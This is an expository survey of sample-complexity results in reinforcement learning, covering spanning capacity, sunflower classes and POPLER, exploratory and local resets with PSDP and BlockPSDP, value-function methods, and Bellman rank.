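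The crucial assumption is "persistence of excitation", a standard condition in control engineering. For any starting state and any candidate's policy, action noise of variance σ² must give every false model a mean squared prediction error of at least Δσ², averaged over M steps (after a rescaling for large states). Evidence against all the false models therefore accumulates at the same time. If S is the total variance of the noise so far, the learner draws any particular false model with probability at most exp(−cΔS), for a constant c. Summing over the m models shows that the chance of drawing a false one at step k is below about 1/k² once S reaches (ln m + 2·ln k)/(cΔ). The noise adds a loss proportional to d_u·S, which gives the bound, and the wrong draws add only a constant because the sum of 1/k² is finite.

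The lock has discrete actions, so it lies outside this setting, but it shows what the assumption rules out. A false lock model and the true one differ on only two of the N action sequences. The average discrepancy under random play is therefore of order 1/N, and dividing ln N by it brings back the factor N. The decision-estimation coefficient is a general measure of how informative experiments are, but Muehlebach and colleagues note that its existing theory does not directly cover their setting, where states, actions and costs depend on one another over a single run and the system has to stay stable.

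It is less clear how often real systems satisfy the condition. Muehlebach and colleagues show that linear systems generally do if noise in the actions can reach every direction of the state. For nonlinear systems, they prove a weaker result that covers one starting state and one policy at a time, whereas the theorem needs a single Δ for all starting states and policies. The theorem also requires smooth costs and dynamics, and small disturbances of the action must not lead to unbounded cost. The constants still depend on time, growing exponentially with M, because costs can grow exponentially while the learner follows a wrong model.

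Earlier methods for this kind of problem treated the candidate controllers as bandit arms and learned mainly about the controller in use. For one such method, Muehlebach and colleagues cite a regret bound of order m^(1/3)·T^(2/3), plus a term exponential in the number of controllers that might destabilise the system. Their own bound for models with p real parameters is of order √(d_u·T·p), up to a logarithm of T. It therefore grows polynomially with p, whereas a bound linear in the size of a cover of the model class would grow exponentially.

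They also tested the algorithm on a simulated linear system with 20 state variables and five inputs, using lists of 10 to 10,000 models and 40 runs for each length. The regret levelled off after a short initial phase even for the longest list. These lists suit the method because the false models are random draws that differ from the truth in hundreds of parameters. The closest of 10,000 such models is only slightly closer to the truth than the closest of 10, so Δ hardly shrinks as the list grows.

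## Policy classes that can be learned without assumptions on the environment

Suppose a machine runs for H steps, and at each step an operator can press a button or wait. The policy class has one policy for each state, which presses the button in that state and waits in all others. If the machine has more than 2^H states, the class has more than 2^H policies. There are also 2^H possible action sequences, so all three terms in the no-free-lunch bound, min(A^H, |Π|, S·A)/ε², are exponential in H. Yet Jia and colleagues show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough to learn this class in any environment.

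An episode under any of these policies contains at most one press, so the learner can replace uniformly random play with H+1 fixed plans: never press, or press only at step h, whatever the state. It picks a plan uniformly at random for each episode. Every trajectory that a policy in the class can produce matches exactly one plan, so the importance-sampling weight is H+1 instead of 2^H, and the variance shrinks accordingly. For 20 steps and a million policies, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, this reduces the number of episodes from 14.7 billion to about 294,000.

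### Spanning capacity

To generalise from this example, Jia and colleagues define a measure that depends only on the policy class Π. In a deterministic environment, which has a single start state and no randomness, each policy in Π follows one path. The spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest number of distinct state-action pairs that these paths contain at a single step, where the maximum is over all steps and all deterministic environments with the given states, actions and horizon.

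In a contextual bandit, a deterministic environment has one context and at most A actions, so the capacity is at most A. For longer episodes, the capacity is at most min(A^H, |Π|, S·A) and can be far smaller. The table gives the capacity of some classes with two actions and a very large number of states.

| What the policies in the class may do | Spanning capacity | For H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 2^H | 1,048,576 |
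| Press in one state | H + 1 | 21 |
| Press in at most two states | 1 + H + H(H−1)/2 | 211 |
| Choose freely in one "inspection" state per step, wait elsewhere | H + 1 | 21 |
| Press if a displayed number is below a fixed cutoff | 2^H | 1,048,576 |

The inspection class contains 2^H policies, which together can produce every sequence of actions. Its capacity is small because paths can split only at inspection states, and each step has only one such state.

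The cutoff class has exponential capacity, even though each policy has a single parameter. Li proves this with a binary search tree. Each state displays a number, and pressing leads to a larger number while waiting leads to a smaller one. Following a policy therefore amounts to a binary search for its cutoff, and after H steps, 2^H different cutoffs have led to 2^H different states. Linear policies, which choose the action with the highest linear score, have exponential capacity for the same reason.

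Randomness in the environment cannot increase the capacity. The natural counterpart of the count for a random environment is the coverability coefficient, which is the sum, over all state-action pairs at a step, of the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches that pair. Jia and colleagues prove that the maximum of this sum over all environments and steps equals C(Π).

### Bounds with a generative model

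With a generative model, the learner can use the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues with one change: it samples a state-action pair only if some policy in Π reaches it in the current tree. Each tree then takes at most H·C(Π) calls instead of about A^H, and the number of trees is the same as before. The total is of order

H·C(Π)·log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

calls, as many as in C(Π)·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes. For the class that presses in one state, a tree of 20 steps takes at most 230 calls. The 3,501 trees that a million policies require take about 805,000 calls, against 7.3 billion for full trees.

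Jia and colleagues also prove that every class requires at least on the order of

C(Π)·log(1/δ) / ε²

calls. They take the deterministic environment and step at which the class reaches the most pairs, and give one of those pairs a slightly higher reward than the others. Even a learner that knows all the transitions then faces a bandit problem with C(Π) arms.

For fixed δ, the bounds differ by a factor of about H·log|Π|. The factor H arises because the upper bound includes calls at every level of the tree, while the lower bound includes calls at only one. The logarithm comes from the union bound over policies, which the bandit argument does not use.

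### Why online access is harder

If transitions are deterministic, the same bounds hold for the number of episodes in online play, because the learner can return to any state by repeating the actions that led there. In a random environment with many states, the learner may never see the same state twice, and a small spanning capacity is then not enough.

For any whole number ℓ from 2 to H, Jia and colleagues construct a class of order 1/ε^ℓ policies with a capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). Any online learner needs at least on the order of

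min(1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3))

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 7/8. With a simulator, the exponent of 1/ε is always 2, whereas here it grows with ℓ. Setting ℓ = √H and ε = 2^(−√H) makes the number of episodes exponential in H, while the capacity is only exponential in √H·log H. No polynomial in the capacity, H and 1/ε can therefore bound the number of episodes for every class.

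The theorem proves the separation only for high accuracy, when ε is smaller than about 1/(100H), and near that value the lower bound is still below H^(4ℓ+2). The theorem does not settle whether online learning is also much harder when ε is a constant such as 0.1.

The hard environment contains 2^(2H) combination locks, and each episode starts in a random one. In about a fraction ε of the locks, the best policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and any deviation from it lowers that probability to 1/2. In the other locks, the final reward is a fair coin flip whatever the learner does. Each lock has two states per step after the first, one good and one bad, labelled at random. On its first visit to a lock, the learner can't tell whether it has left the good path, or even whether its actions affect the reward.

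The learner would need about 2^H episodes before it could expect to meet any lock twice, so it has to learn from single coin flips in different locks. No two of the policies for which a given lock matters choose the same action sequence there, so one episode gives evidence about at most one of them. As long as the number of policies is below 2^(H/3), the lower bound is about a twentieth of that number. The number of episodes needed is therefore proportional to the size of the class, as it is when the learner tests each policy separately.

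A simulator removes the difficulty by letting the learner stay in one lock and try other actions from the same states. Each step has at most four state-action pairs, so a trajectory tree takes at most 4H calls. On the order of H·log|Π|/ε² calls are enough to estimate the value of every policy in this environment.

### The sunflower property and POPLER

The locks are hard to learn online because any two policies in the class can differ on a large share of the states. Jia and colleagues describe the sunflower, a type of class whose policies differ in a more limited way. A sunflower has a core of at most K policies, which need not belong to Π, and each policy π in Π has a set of at most D exceptional states. For any stretch of a trajectory that π could produce, either some core policy could also have produced it, or the stretch enters one of π's exceptional states after its first state.

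For the class that presses in one state, the H+1 fixed plans form a core, and the class needs no exceptional states. The same core works for the inspection class, with the H inspection states as exceptional states. After leaving an inspection state, a policy waits until it reaches the next one, so its behaviour in between matches one of the plans.

The algorithm for such classes is POPLER (Policy Optimization by Learning ε-Reachable States). For each policy π, it compresses the environment into a small chain whose nodes are the start, the end and the policy's exceptional states. The link from x to x′ records the probability that x′ is the next exceptional state the policy enters after x, and the expected reward along the way. Because the policy is fixed, the chain involves no choice of actions, and a backward calculation through it gives V(π) exactly.

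The learner has to estimate these links for all policies from shared data:

1. Play episodes in which a randomly chosen core policy selects all the actions.
2. For each policy in Π, estimate the links of its chain from the data so far, using importance sampling over the core policies. From these links, calculate the probability that the policy reaches each exceptional state that has no data yet.
3. If the probability for a state exceeds ε/(6D), collect data there. Run the policy that reaches it, and on arrival switch to a randomly chosen core policy for the rest of the episode.
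4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no policy has such a state left.
5. Calculate each policy's value from its estimated chain and return the policy with the highest value.

The third step could be a problem because there may be as many exceptional states, across all policies, as there are policies. The spanning capacity C(Π) limits how many of them need data. Each state that passes the test adds at least about ε/D to the sum of reach probabilities, which is at most C(Π) at any step, so at most about D·C(Π)/ε states per step can pass. Ignoring the rest biases the estimates, but a policy has at most D of these states and reaches each with probability of order ε/D, so its estimated value is off by at most order ε.

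Jia and colleagues prove that POPLER needs

(1/ε² + H·D⁶·C(Π)/ε⁴) · K²·log(|Π|/δ)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in H for every class in the table whose capacity is polynomial, but the powers are high. For the inspection class with 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2·10¹⁸ episodes, far more than the 14.7 billion for random play. Leaving aside the constants and logarithms that the theorem omits, it falls below the figure for random play only at about 64 steps. POPLER also evaluates each policy in turn, so its running time is polynomial in |Π| and not in log|Π|.

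The sunflower property without small capacity is not enough either. Consider a class with one policy for every path through a binary tree, where each policy waits in all states off its path. This class has a small core and at most H exceptional states per policy, but its policies together reach all 2^H leaves, so even a learner with a simulator needs exponentially many samples.

Li leaves open whether every sample-efficient class must have some form of the sunflower property, as all the examples in the thesis do. Li also leaves open whether about (1/ε)^(c·log C(Π)) episodes, for some constant c, are always enough, which would roughly match the lower bound from the locks.

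### Infinite policy classes

If a policy class Π is infinite, so is log|Π|, but its policies may still differ in only finitely many ways on the data. Li uses this to replace log|Π| with the Natarajan dimension d_N, which generalises the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension to more than two actions. This dimension is the size of the largest set of states where each state can be assigned two different actions such that, for every way of choosing one of the two in each state, some policy in the class makes those choices.

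Suppose the learner has sampled n trajectory trees. A policy's values on them depend only on its actions in at most n·H·C(Π) states. The number of different action patterns on that many states grows only polynomially, with exponent d_N, so its logarithm is about d_N times a logarithmic factor. Applying the earlier argument to patterns instead of policies gives an upper bound of

H·C(Π)·(d_N + log(1/δ)) / ε²

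calls, up to logarithmic factors. The class that presses in one state has dimension 1 however many states there are, so the cost of learning it need not grow with the number of states at all. The cutoff class also has dimension 1, despite its exponential capacity.

Li's lower bound contains the sum of the two measures instead of their product:

(C(Π) + d_N/H)·log(1/δ) / ε².

The second term comes from a classification problem. Some step contains at least d_N/H of the states in the definition of the dimension, and the environment can send the learner to a random one of these states, where it has to choose between two actions. Li does not know whether the sum can be strengthened to a product.

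For one-step problems, neither form is right for every class. Consider the class of all rules on 1,000 contexts with 1,000 actions each. The capacity and the dimension are both 1,000, and the contextual bandit bound requires on the order of 10⁶/ε² samples. Now suppose that one context allows all 1,000 actions and the other 999 allow two each. The capacity and the dimension are unchanged, but the learner can treat each context as a separate bandit problem, so the number of samples it needs depends on the total number of context-action pairs, which is 2,998. About 3,000/ε² samples are then enough, up to logarithmic factors. The correct formula must therefore depend on more than the capacity and the dimension.

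The sample complexity also depends on the form of the reward. In classification, where only the correct label earns a reward, *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that (A⁹ + 1/ε²)·d_N samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, which is fewer than A·d_N/ε² when ε is small.

### Why the learner cannot adapt to an easy environment

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class, and a particular environment may be much easier. An environment's coverability coefficient can be 2 even when the class's spanning capacity is 2^H. Jia and colleagues asked whether this coefficient determines how many samples a learner with a generative model needs in a given environment. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that it does not.

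Their example is a version of the combination lock, with two actions and hidden good and bad states, in which the learner may never see the same observation twice. The class contains the 2^H fixed action sequences. For each hidden state, some policy reaches it with probability 1, so the coverability coefficient, counted over states, is 2. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class within 1/8 of the best still needs exponentially many simulator calls in H.

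A simulator would normally let the learner start near the end of the lock and work backwards. To prevent this, the construction gives the good state 2^H of the 2^(2H) possible observations at each step after the first. An observation the learner picks at random is almost certainly a bad one, from which no action leads to a reward. If the learner plays forward from the start instead, each transition produces a new observation that does not reveal whether the last action was correct, so the learner has to guess the whole sequence.

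The class in this example even satisfies policy completeness, a much stronger condition than realizability. This means that for every policy in the class that the learner might follow from the next step on, the class also contains a policy that picks the best current action in every state. Li concludes that policy-gradient methods' well-known difficulty with exploration comes from a limit on the available information, which a better optimisation method could not overcome.

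A realizable value-function class would provide more information. Li cites an algorithm that uses such a class F and can return to states it has already visited. Its sample complexity is polynomial in the coverability coefficient, H, log|F| and 1/ε. This is consistent with the lower bound because a value function for the lock must distinguish good observations from bad ones, and there are so many ways to divide them that log|F| is exponential in H.

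Expert advice can also replace exploration if the class is realizable, meaning that Π contains the optimal policy. Suppose the learner is told Q⋆ for all actions in every state it visits. It can then work out how much each policy in the class would lose by its choice there, as it could from a labelled example in supervised learning. Jia and colleagues show that under realizability, a number of episodes polynomial in log|Π|, H and 1/ε is enough, with no dependence on the spanning capacity. Without realizability, the learner may still need on the order of C(Π) episodes, even when some policy in Π has the same value as the optimal policy from the initial state.

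## Learning policies when the learner can restart from chosen states

A learner that can only play whole episodes has to get through the early steps before it can practise the late ones. One that can restart in the middle of an episode may be able to learn the last step first and work backwards.

The theory covers two kinds of restart. With local resets, the learner can return to any state it has already visited, as a player reloads a saved game. This is weaker than a generative model, which also lets the learner sample transitions from states it has never visited. With resets from an exploratory distribution μ, the learner can start an episode at any step h from a random state drawn from μ_h. It doesn't choose the state, and it may never see the same one twice. An episode that starts late still counts as one trajectory.

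### How well the restarts cover the environment

An exploratory distribution is useful only if it includes the states that matter. Write dₕ(x) for the probability that a policy is in state x at step h. Three coefficients measure the coverage of μ:

- Policy-class concentrability is the largest ratio dₕ(x)/μₕ(x) over all steps, states and policies in Π.
- All-policy concentrability is the same maximum over every possible policy, in Π or not.
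- Pushforward concentrability is the largest ratio P(x′ | x, a)/μₕ₊₁(x′), where P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x at step h leads to x′.

If the first coefficient is 4, no policy in the class visits any state with more than four times its probability under μ. Each coefficient is at most as large as the next, and can be much smaller. Suppose an episode starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states, and each leads to its own successor whatever the learner does. If μ is uniform over the successors, it matches the distribution of states that every policy visits after the first step, so the first two coefficients are 1. But each transition leads with probability 1 to a state that has probability 1/1,000 under μ, so the pushforward coefficient is 1,000.

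### Policy search by dynamic programming

The classical algorithm for exploratory resets is Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which dates from 2003. It learns a rule for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the first. For step h it does the following:

1. Draw a state from μ_h, play one uniformly random action, and follow the rules already learned for the remaining steps.
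2. Repeat this n times and record the total rewards.
3. Among the rules that policies in Π use at step h, keep the one with the highest average reward after importance sampling.

Only one action per episode is random, so each step is a contextual bandit problem and the importance weight is A instead of A^H. The chosen rule is within η of the best available one, on average over μ_h, where η is of order √(A·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

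To bound the total loss, compare the learned policy with an optimal policy π⋆. The difference in value is a sum over steps. Each term is the average amount by which the learned rule's action is worse than that of π⋆, in the states that π⋆ visits, if the learner follows its own rules afterwards. Suppose the learned rule is within η of the best action on average over μ_h. Since π⋆ visits no state more than C times as often as μ_h, the term is at most C·η. The H terms add up to at most H·C·η, as Li shows in the thesis on agnostic learning. Setting this equal to ε, solving for n and multiplying by the H steps gives a total of order

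A·H³·C²·log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

trajectories. For two actions, C = 4, a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 430 million at 20 steps and 3.4 billion at 40 steps, leaving constants aside. The corresponding figures for random play are 1.8 billion and 1.8·10¹⁵.

The argument assumes that some rule in the class chooses a near-best action in every state, given the rules already learned for later steps. Policy completeness guarantees this, but realizability guarantees only that the class contains the best rule for a learner that will act optimally later. If the learner will make mistakes in certain later states, its best action now may be one that avoids those states, and the class may contain no rule that does so.

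Li's thesis gives an example where PSDP fails with only two steps, a realizable class and C = 4. Part of μ lies on a state that no policy can reach. Averaged over μ, the right and wrong rules for the second step differ by only a tiny amount γ, so PSDP can easily pick the wrong one. That mistake makes the wrong action at the first step look better, by 3/4 to 1/4, and the returned policy's value falls below the optimum by the entire range of possible values. Since γ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples rules out this failure.

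### Agnostic learning needs both kinds of restart

In their 2025 work on environment access, Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether restarts could replace policy completeness. Local resets alone cannot, because even a learner with a generative model fails on the lock with rare good observations described in the previous section.

An exploratory distribution supplies the good states that are hard to find in that lock, but it isn't enough either. To show this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues add "distractor" states to a lock with hidden states. The learner cannot reach the distractors from the start of an episode, but μ includes them. They have the same hidden action sequence as the good states, except that the last action has the opposite effect on the reward. In the bad states, the reward is a fair coin flip.

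A restart begins in a good state with probability 1/4, a distractor with probability 1/4 and a bad state with probability 1/2. If the learner then plays the correct remaining actions, it earns 1 from the good state, 0 from the distractor and 1/2 on average from the bad state, for an overall average of 1/2. If it gets only the last action wrong, it earns 0 from the good state and 1 from the distractor, so the average is still 1/2. Any earlier mistake leads to a bad state, where the reward is a fair coin flip. The learner therefore learns nothing about the sequence from restarts and has to guess it from the start of the episode. This requires a number of trajectories exponential in H, even though all three coverage coefficients are bounded by constants.

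A learner with both kinds of restart can solve this lock. It draws a last-step state from μ, returns to it several times and tries both actions. The rewards show whether the state is good, bad or a distractor, and the learner can then work backwards to earlier steps.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for block environments, where a few hidden states produce the observations. The algorithm, PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets), builds a "policy emulator", a small model whose states are observations sampled from μ and in which every policy in Π has nearly the same value as in the real environment. When an action leads to a new observation, the learner runs a set of test policies from it, using local resets to repeat each test, and matches it to emulator states where those policies have about the same value. If later tests contradict the emulator, the learner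 revises the transitions responsible.

The number of trajectories is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε, log|Π| and the pushforward coefficient, where S is the number of hidden states. The class need not contain an optimal policy, and the learner needs no list of candidate rules for decoding observations into hidden states. The emulator has to imitate transitions from each of its own states, so the proof uses the pushforward coefficient rather than one of the smaller coefficients.

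### Realizable classes: four hidden states and a second lock

The distractor example works only for a class that contains no optimal policy, since an optimal policy would have to choose different last actions in good states and distractors. The example therefore left open how many trajectories are needed under exploratory resets when the class is realizable, meaning that it contains an optimal policy. In August 2026, Li's *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* showed that the number depends on which coefficient is small. Li used OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro to obtain the results.

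Even with realizability, small all-policy concentrability alone does not guarantee sample-efficient learning. Li constructs environments where this coefficient is at most 4 and the class of 2^H fixed action sequences contains an optimal policy, but any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs a number of trajectories exponential in H.

Each step has a good, a bad, a "verifier" and a neutral state, which the learner cannot tell apart. An episode starts in the good state. In the first half of the episode, a mistake leads from the good state to the bad one, or from the verifier state to the neutral one. In the second half, no action leads out of the good state, but a mistake in the verifier state leads to the bad one. A learner that reaches the bad or neutral state stays there for the rest of the episode. The reward comes at the end and is 1 in the verifier state, 1/2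 in the good and neutral states, and 0 in the bad state.

From the start of an episode, the learner earns a reward only if its first H/2 actions are all correct. Restarts in the second half begin in good or bad states, where actions make no difference. Restarts in the first half begin in each of the four states with equal probability, and have these outcomes:

| Actions after the restart | Good | Bad | Verifier | Neutral |
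|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the first half | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mistakes only in the second half | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All correct | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first two rows, the learner sees 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. To see anything else, it has to guess at least H/2 actions correctly in one attempt. With 40 steps and two actions, the chance of doing so is at most about one in a million per attempt. PSDP cannot work backwards from the middle because it would first need to know the correct actions for the second half. Those actions matter only in verifier states, and restarts in the second half never put the learner in one.

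The all-policy coefficient can be small despite this omission because no policy reaches a verifier state from the start. Pushforward concentrability rules out the omission because any μ that includes verifier states at one step must also give enough probability to the states they lead to.

### BlockPSDP and the square root of the horizon

With a realizable class and pushforward coefficient C, PSDP no longer fails completely, but its errors can grow by a factor of C at every step. Li's thesis proves that in the worst case it needs exponentially many trajectories in H. Random play makes no intermediate choices whose errors could grow, but the number of trajectories it needs is multiplied by A at every step.

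BlockPSDP combines the two. It divides the episode into K blocks of L = H/K steps and learns the blocks from last to first. For each block, it draws a state from μ at the block's first step, plays L uniformly random actions and then follows the rules it has learned for later blocks. It estimates the value of every candidate for the whole block by importance sampling with weight A^L. Finding a candidate within η of the best takes on the order of A^L·log(|Π|/δ)/η² trajectories.

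Let e_k be the loss from following the learned rules instead of π⋆ from block k onwards, averaged over states from μ. Choosing within the block costs at most η. The rest of the loss comes from later blocks, starting from wherever π⋆ would be at the next boundary. Whatever happened inside the block, the learner arrives there through a single transition, so its distribution exceeds μ by at most a factor of C. Therefore

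e_k ≤ η + C·e_{k+1}

and a block of ten steps multiplies the error no more than a block of one. Realizability enters here because π⋆ is at least as good as the learned rules in every state. Without it, gains in some states could hide losses in others, and changing the distribution could magnify the loss by more than C.

Applying the inequality K−1 times gives e₁ ≤ K·C^(K−1)·η. To make this at most ε, the learner needs η = ε/(K·C^(K−1)), and the total for all K blocks is of order

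K³·A^(H/K)·C^(2(K−1))·log(K|Π|/δ) / ε².

More blocks reduce the power of A and increase the power of C. With K = √H, both exponents are of order √H, and Li states the bound as

(AC)^(2√H)·H^(3/2)·log(H|Π|/δ) / ε².

This eventually grows much more slowly than A^H, but it may not be smaller until H is large. For A = 2 and C = 8, the first factor is 16^(2√H) = 2^(8√H), which is smaller than 2^H only when H > 64.

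The proof gives a tighter bound than the one stated, with A^√H in place of A^(2√H) and a slightly smaller power of C. For A = 2 and C = 8, this makes the factor 2^(7√H−6), and the crossover comes at 36 steps. Because errors at boundaries raise this factor more than random actions do here, fewer, longer blocks are better still. The table gives the exponential factors for the same A and C, without K³, which is at most 1,000 here.

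| Horizon | Random play | Bound as stated | Proof, √H blocks | Proof, best equal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2¹⁶ | 2³² | 2²² | 2¹⁴ (2 blocks) |
| 36 | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁸ | 2³⁶ | 2²⁴ (2 or 3 blocks) |
| 64 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁵⁰ | 2³⁴ (4 blocks) |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁴³ (4 blocks) |

The best number of blocks is about √(H·log A/(2·log C)), so the exponent still grows with √H. Even with this choice, the factor at 64 steps is about 17 billion, not counting the extra samples needed for accuracy.

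### Why the square root is necessary

Li also proves that the worst-case sample complexity of any algorithm of the same kind grows exponentially in √H. The pushforward coefficient is at most 8 in the hard environments. Each environment has a hidden key, which is a sequence of √H actions, and each policy in the class repeats one candidate key in all √H blocks.

Each step has a "real" state, a "decoy" state, a winning state and a losing state. Once the learner reaches a winning or losing state, no action can change the outcome. The episode starts in the real state. From a real state in block k, entering the rest of the key wins with probability 4^(−k), and a mistake loses. From a decoy state in block k, a mistake wins with probability 4^(−(k+1)), while entering the rest of the key leads to the real state at the start of the next block, where the learner has to enter the full key for the same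 chance of winning.

Restarts provide four decoys for every real state, a ratio chosen to hide the key. If the learner enters the rest of the key correctly in one block but not in the next, real states raise its chance of winning by 4^(−k)/8 and decoys lower it by the same amount, so its overall chance is the same as after a mistake. To detect any difference, it must also guess the whole key in the next block, which takes on the order of 2^√H attempts.

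No later block hides the last block's signal, but winning there is so rare that the learner needs on the order of 16^√H trajectories to detect the effect of a correct action. Using fewer blocks would make this signal easier to detect, while using more would shorten the key and make it easier to guess. With √H blocks, guessing the key and detecting the signal both require a number of samples exponential in √H.

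The upper and lower bounds have the same power of H in the exponent but different constants in front of it. At 64 steps, the hard class has only 256 policies, so the learner could test each one separately. That number is far below the 17 billion in the upper bound.

### Value functions and gradients as extra information

Local resets are far more useful to a learner that starts with a realizable value-function class F. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, developed SimGolf, the algorithm for this case mentioned in the previous section. It needs on the order of

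H⁵·C²·log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Here C is the coverability coefficient, the best all-policy concentrability that any distribution over states and actions could achieve. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution. Mhammedi and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. This includes every environment with total reward at most 1, so the bound applies here unchanged.

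Resets help because they let the learner check the Bellman equation directly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct value function assigns 1/2 to the action, but each next state is worth 0 or 1, so its squared error on any single sample is 1/4. A false candidate that assigns 1/2 to the action and to both next states has an error of zero. With local resets, the learner can repeat the action K times from the same state and average over the next states. The correct candidate's expected squared error then falls to 1/(4K), and the learner can use the same K samples to test every other candidate in F. The learner can't check a policy class this way, because a policy doesn't assign a value to the next state.

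SimGolf must search the whole class for the most optimistic remaining candidate, which may be computationally infeasible. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm, RVFS, under stronger assumptions that include pushforward coverage. Its bound is of order C⁸·H²³·A/ε¹³, where C is now the pushforward coefficient of the best possible distribution. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε¹³ alone is 10¹³.

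Another line of work replaces restarts with an assumption about gradients. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) assumes that the gap in value between a policy and the best in its class is at most ν times the largest first-order improvement, given by the gradient of the policy's value, in the direction of another policy in the class, plus a fixed error. This condition is weaker than completeness and coverage together, and it allows classes that don't contain an optimal policy.

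Under this assumption, the paper's version of Conservative Policy Iteration, which repeatedly mixes a little of an improved policy into the current one, needs about 8(2ν² + 1)·H²/ε updates if the policy search at each update is accurate enough. The paper uses discounted costs of up to 1 per step and an effective horizon H, so its values are divided by H in this formula. For convex classes, the paper also gives sample bounds for more practical methods, which depend on the logarithm of the class's covering number and not on the number of states.

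The lock's exponential difficulty reappears in ν. With 20 steps and two actions, a uniformly random policy opens the lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, and the first-order improvement towards the correct sequence is only 20·2⁻²⁰. ν must therefore be at least about 52,000, unless the fixed error covers most of the gap in value between the random policy and the optimal one.

Sherman and colleagues estimated ν while training neural networks on two simple control tasks and two small video games. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. But each policy's gap was relative to the best value reached in the same run, so the estimates cannot reflect a much better policy that the run never came near, such as the one the learner is looking for in a lock.

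### Restarting a text from any prefix

Local resets are easy in text generation. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action appends a token (a word or part of a word), and a program can return to any earlier prefix by copying it. Transitions are not random, so the main uncertainty is about the reward, such as a grade for the finished answer.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a language model that generates H tokens and learns by adjusting d weights for each position, as if only its last layer could change. The learner maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the class contains the optimal policy for this objective and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of

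d²·H² / (β·min(ε, β))

graded answers, up to logarithmic factors. The size of the vocabulary, which is the number of actions, does not appear. The product d·H is the number of adjustable weights and takes the place of the log class size.

The quality of the original model instead affects how much computation the learner needs. Let C be the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any complete answer. The learner can generate many answers and have only the informative ones graded, so a larger C need not increase the number of grades. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework may have to generate on the order of C answers, up to a limit exponential in 1/β, unless it has a constant fraction of all possible answers graded.

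Working on single tokens can reduce this computation. If the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of each token, it can raise the probability of a 20-token answer by a factor of about a million. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that restarts from informative prefixes and learns the last token first, as PSDP does. Its computation depends on the factor of 2 for each token rather than the factor of a million for the whole answer, and it needs a number of graded answers polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. This result requires the optimal policy to have the same simple form at every token, which a simple reward for the whole answer does not guarantee.

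## Value-function classes: Bellman rank and the OLIVE algorithm

SimGolf checks the Bellman equation by returning to a state and sampling several next states from it. A learner with online access can't do this, but it can check the equation on average over the states that a policy visits. Jiang and colleagues used a tree version of the combination lock to show that a realizable value-function class is not enough on its own for efficient learning. They also found a condition under which checking the equation on average makes learning efficient.

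### Average Bellman errors

To test a candidate f at step h, the learner plays some policy π, the roll-in policy, for the first h−1 steps and then follows π_f, the greedy policy for f. The average Bellman error of f is

Bₕ(f, π) = E[ f(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ]

with f equal to zero after the last step. This is the average amount by which f's prediction at step h exceeds the next reward plus f's own prediction one step later. For Q⋆ it is zero for every roll-in policy and every step.

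The errors are averaged with their signs, so chance variation in the next state cancels out. In the previous section's example, where an action leads to a state worth 0 or 1, Q⋆ has an error of +1/2 or −1/2 on each sample, and these errors average to zero.

Real errors can also cancel. If f is inconsistent by +0.2 in half of the states that π visits and by −0.2 in the other half, its average error under π is zero. The learner can detect the error only with a roll-in policy that visits the two halves in different proportions. The sample complexity therefore depends on how many different roll-in policies the learner needs to detect the false candidates.

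### Bellman rank

Jiang and colleagues arrange the errors for each step in a matrix, with one row for each candidate and one column for each candidate's greedy policy, used as the roll-in policy. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of these H matrices. Equivalently, M is the smallest number of components with which one can give every roll-in policy a vector ν(π) and every candidate a vector ξ(f), separately for each step, so that

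Bₕ(f, π) = ⟨ν(π), ξ(f)⟩.

A million candidates produce a matrix with 10¹² entries. If its rank is 10, every column is a combination of the same ten columns.

| Problem | Upper bound on the Bellman rank |
|---|---|
| Small environment | Number of states at a step |
| Low-rank environment | Rank of the transition matrix |
| Reactive problem with hidden states | Number of hidden states |
| Linear dynamics, quadratic value functions of d state variables | d² + 1 |

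In a small environment, ν(π) lists the probability that π is in each state at step h, and ξ(f) lists the error of f in each state. In a low-rank environment, an action leads to one of M hidden factors, and that factor determines the distribution of the next state. Policies differ only in how often they lead to each factor, so M numbers describe a roll-in policy even if there are infinitely many states.

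In a reactive problem, the learner sees an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the hidden state, but the best achievable future reward for each action depends only on that observation. The number of possible observations does not affect the Bellman rank. Block environments are reactive because each observation can come from only one hidden state.

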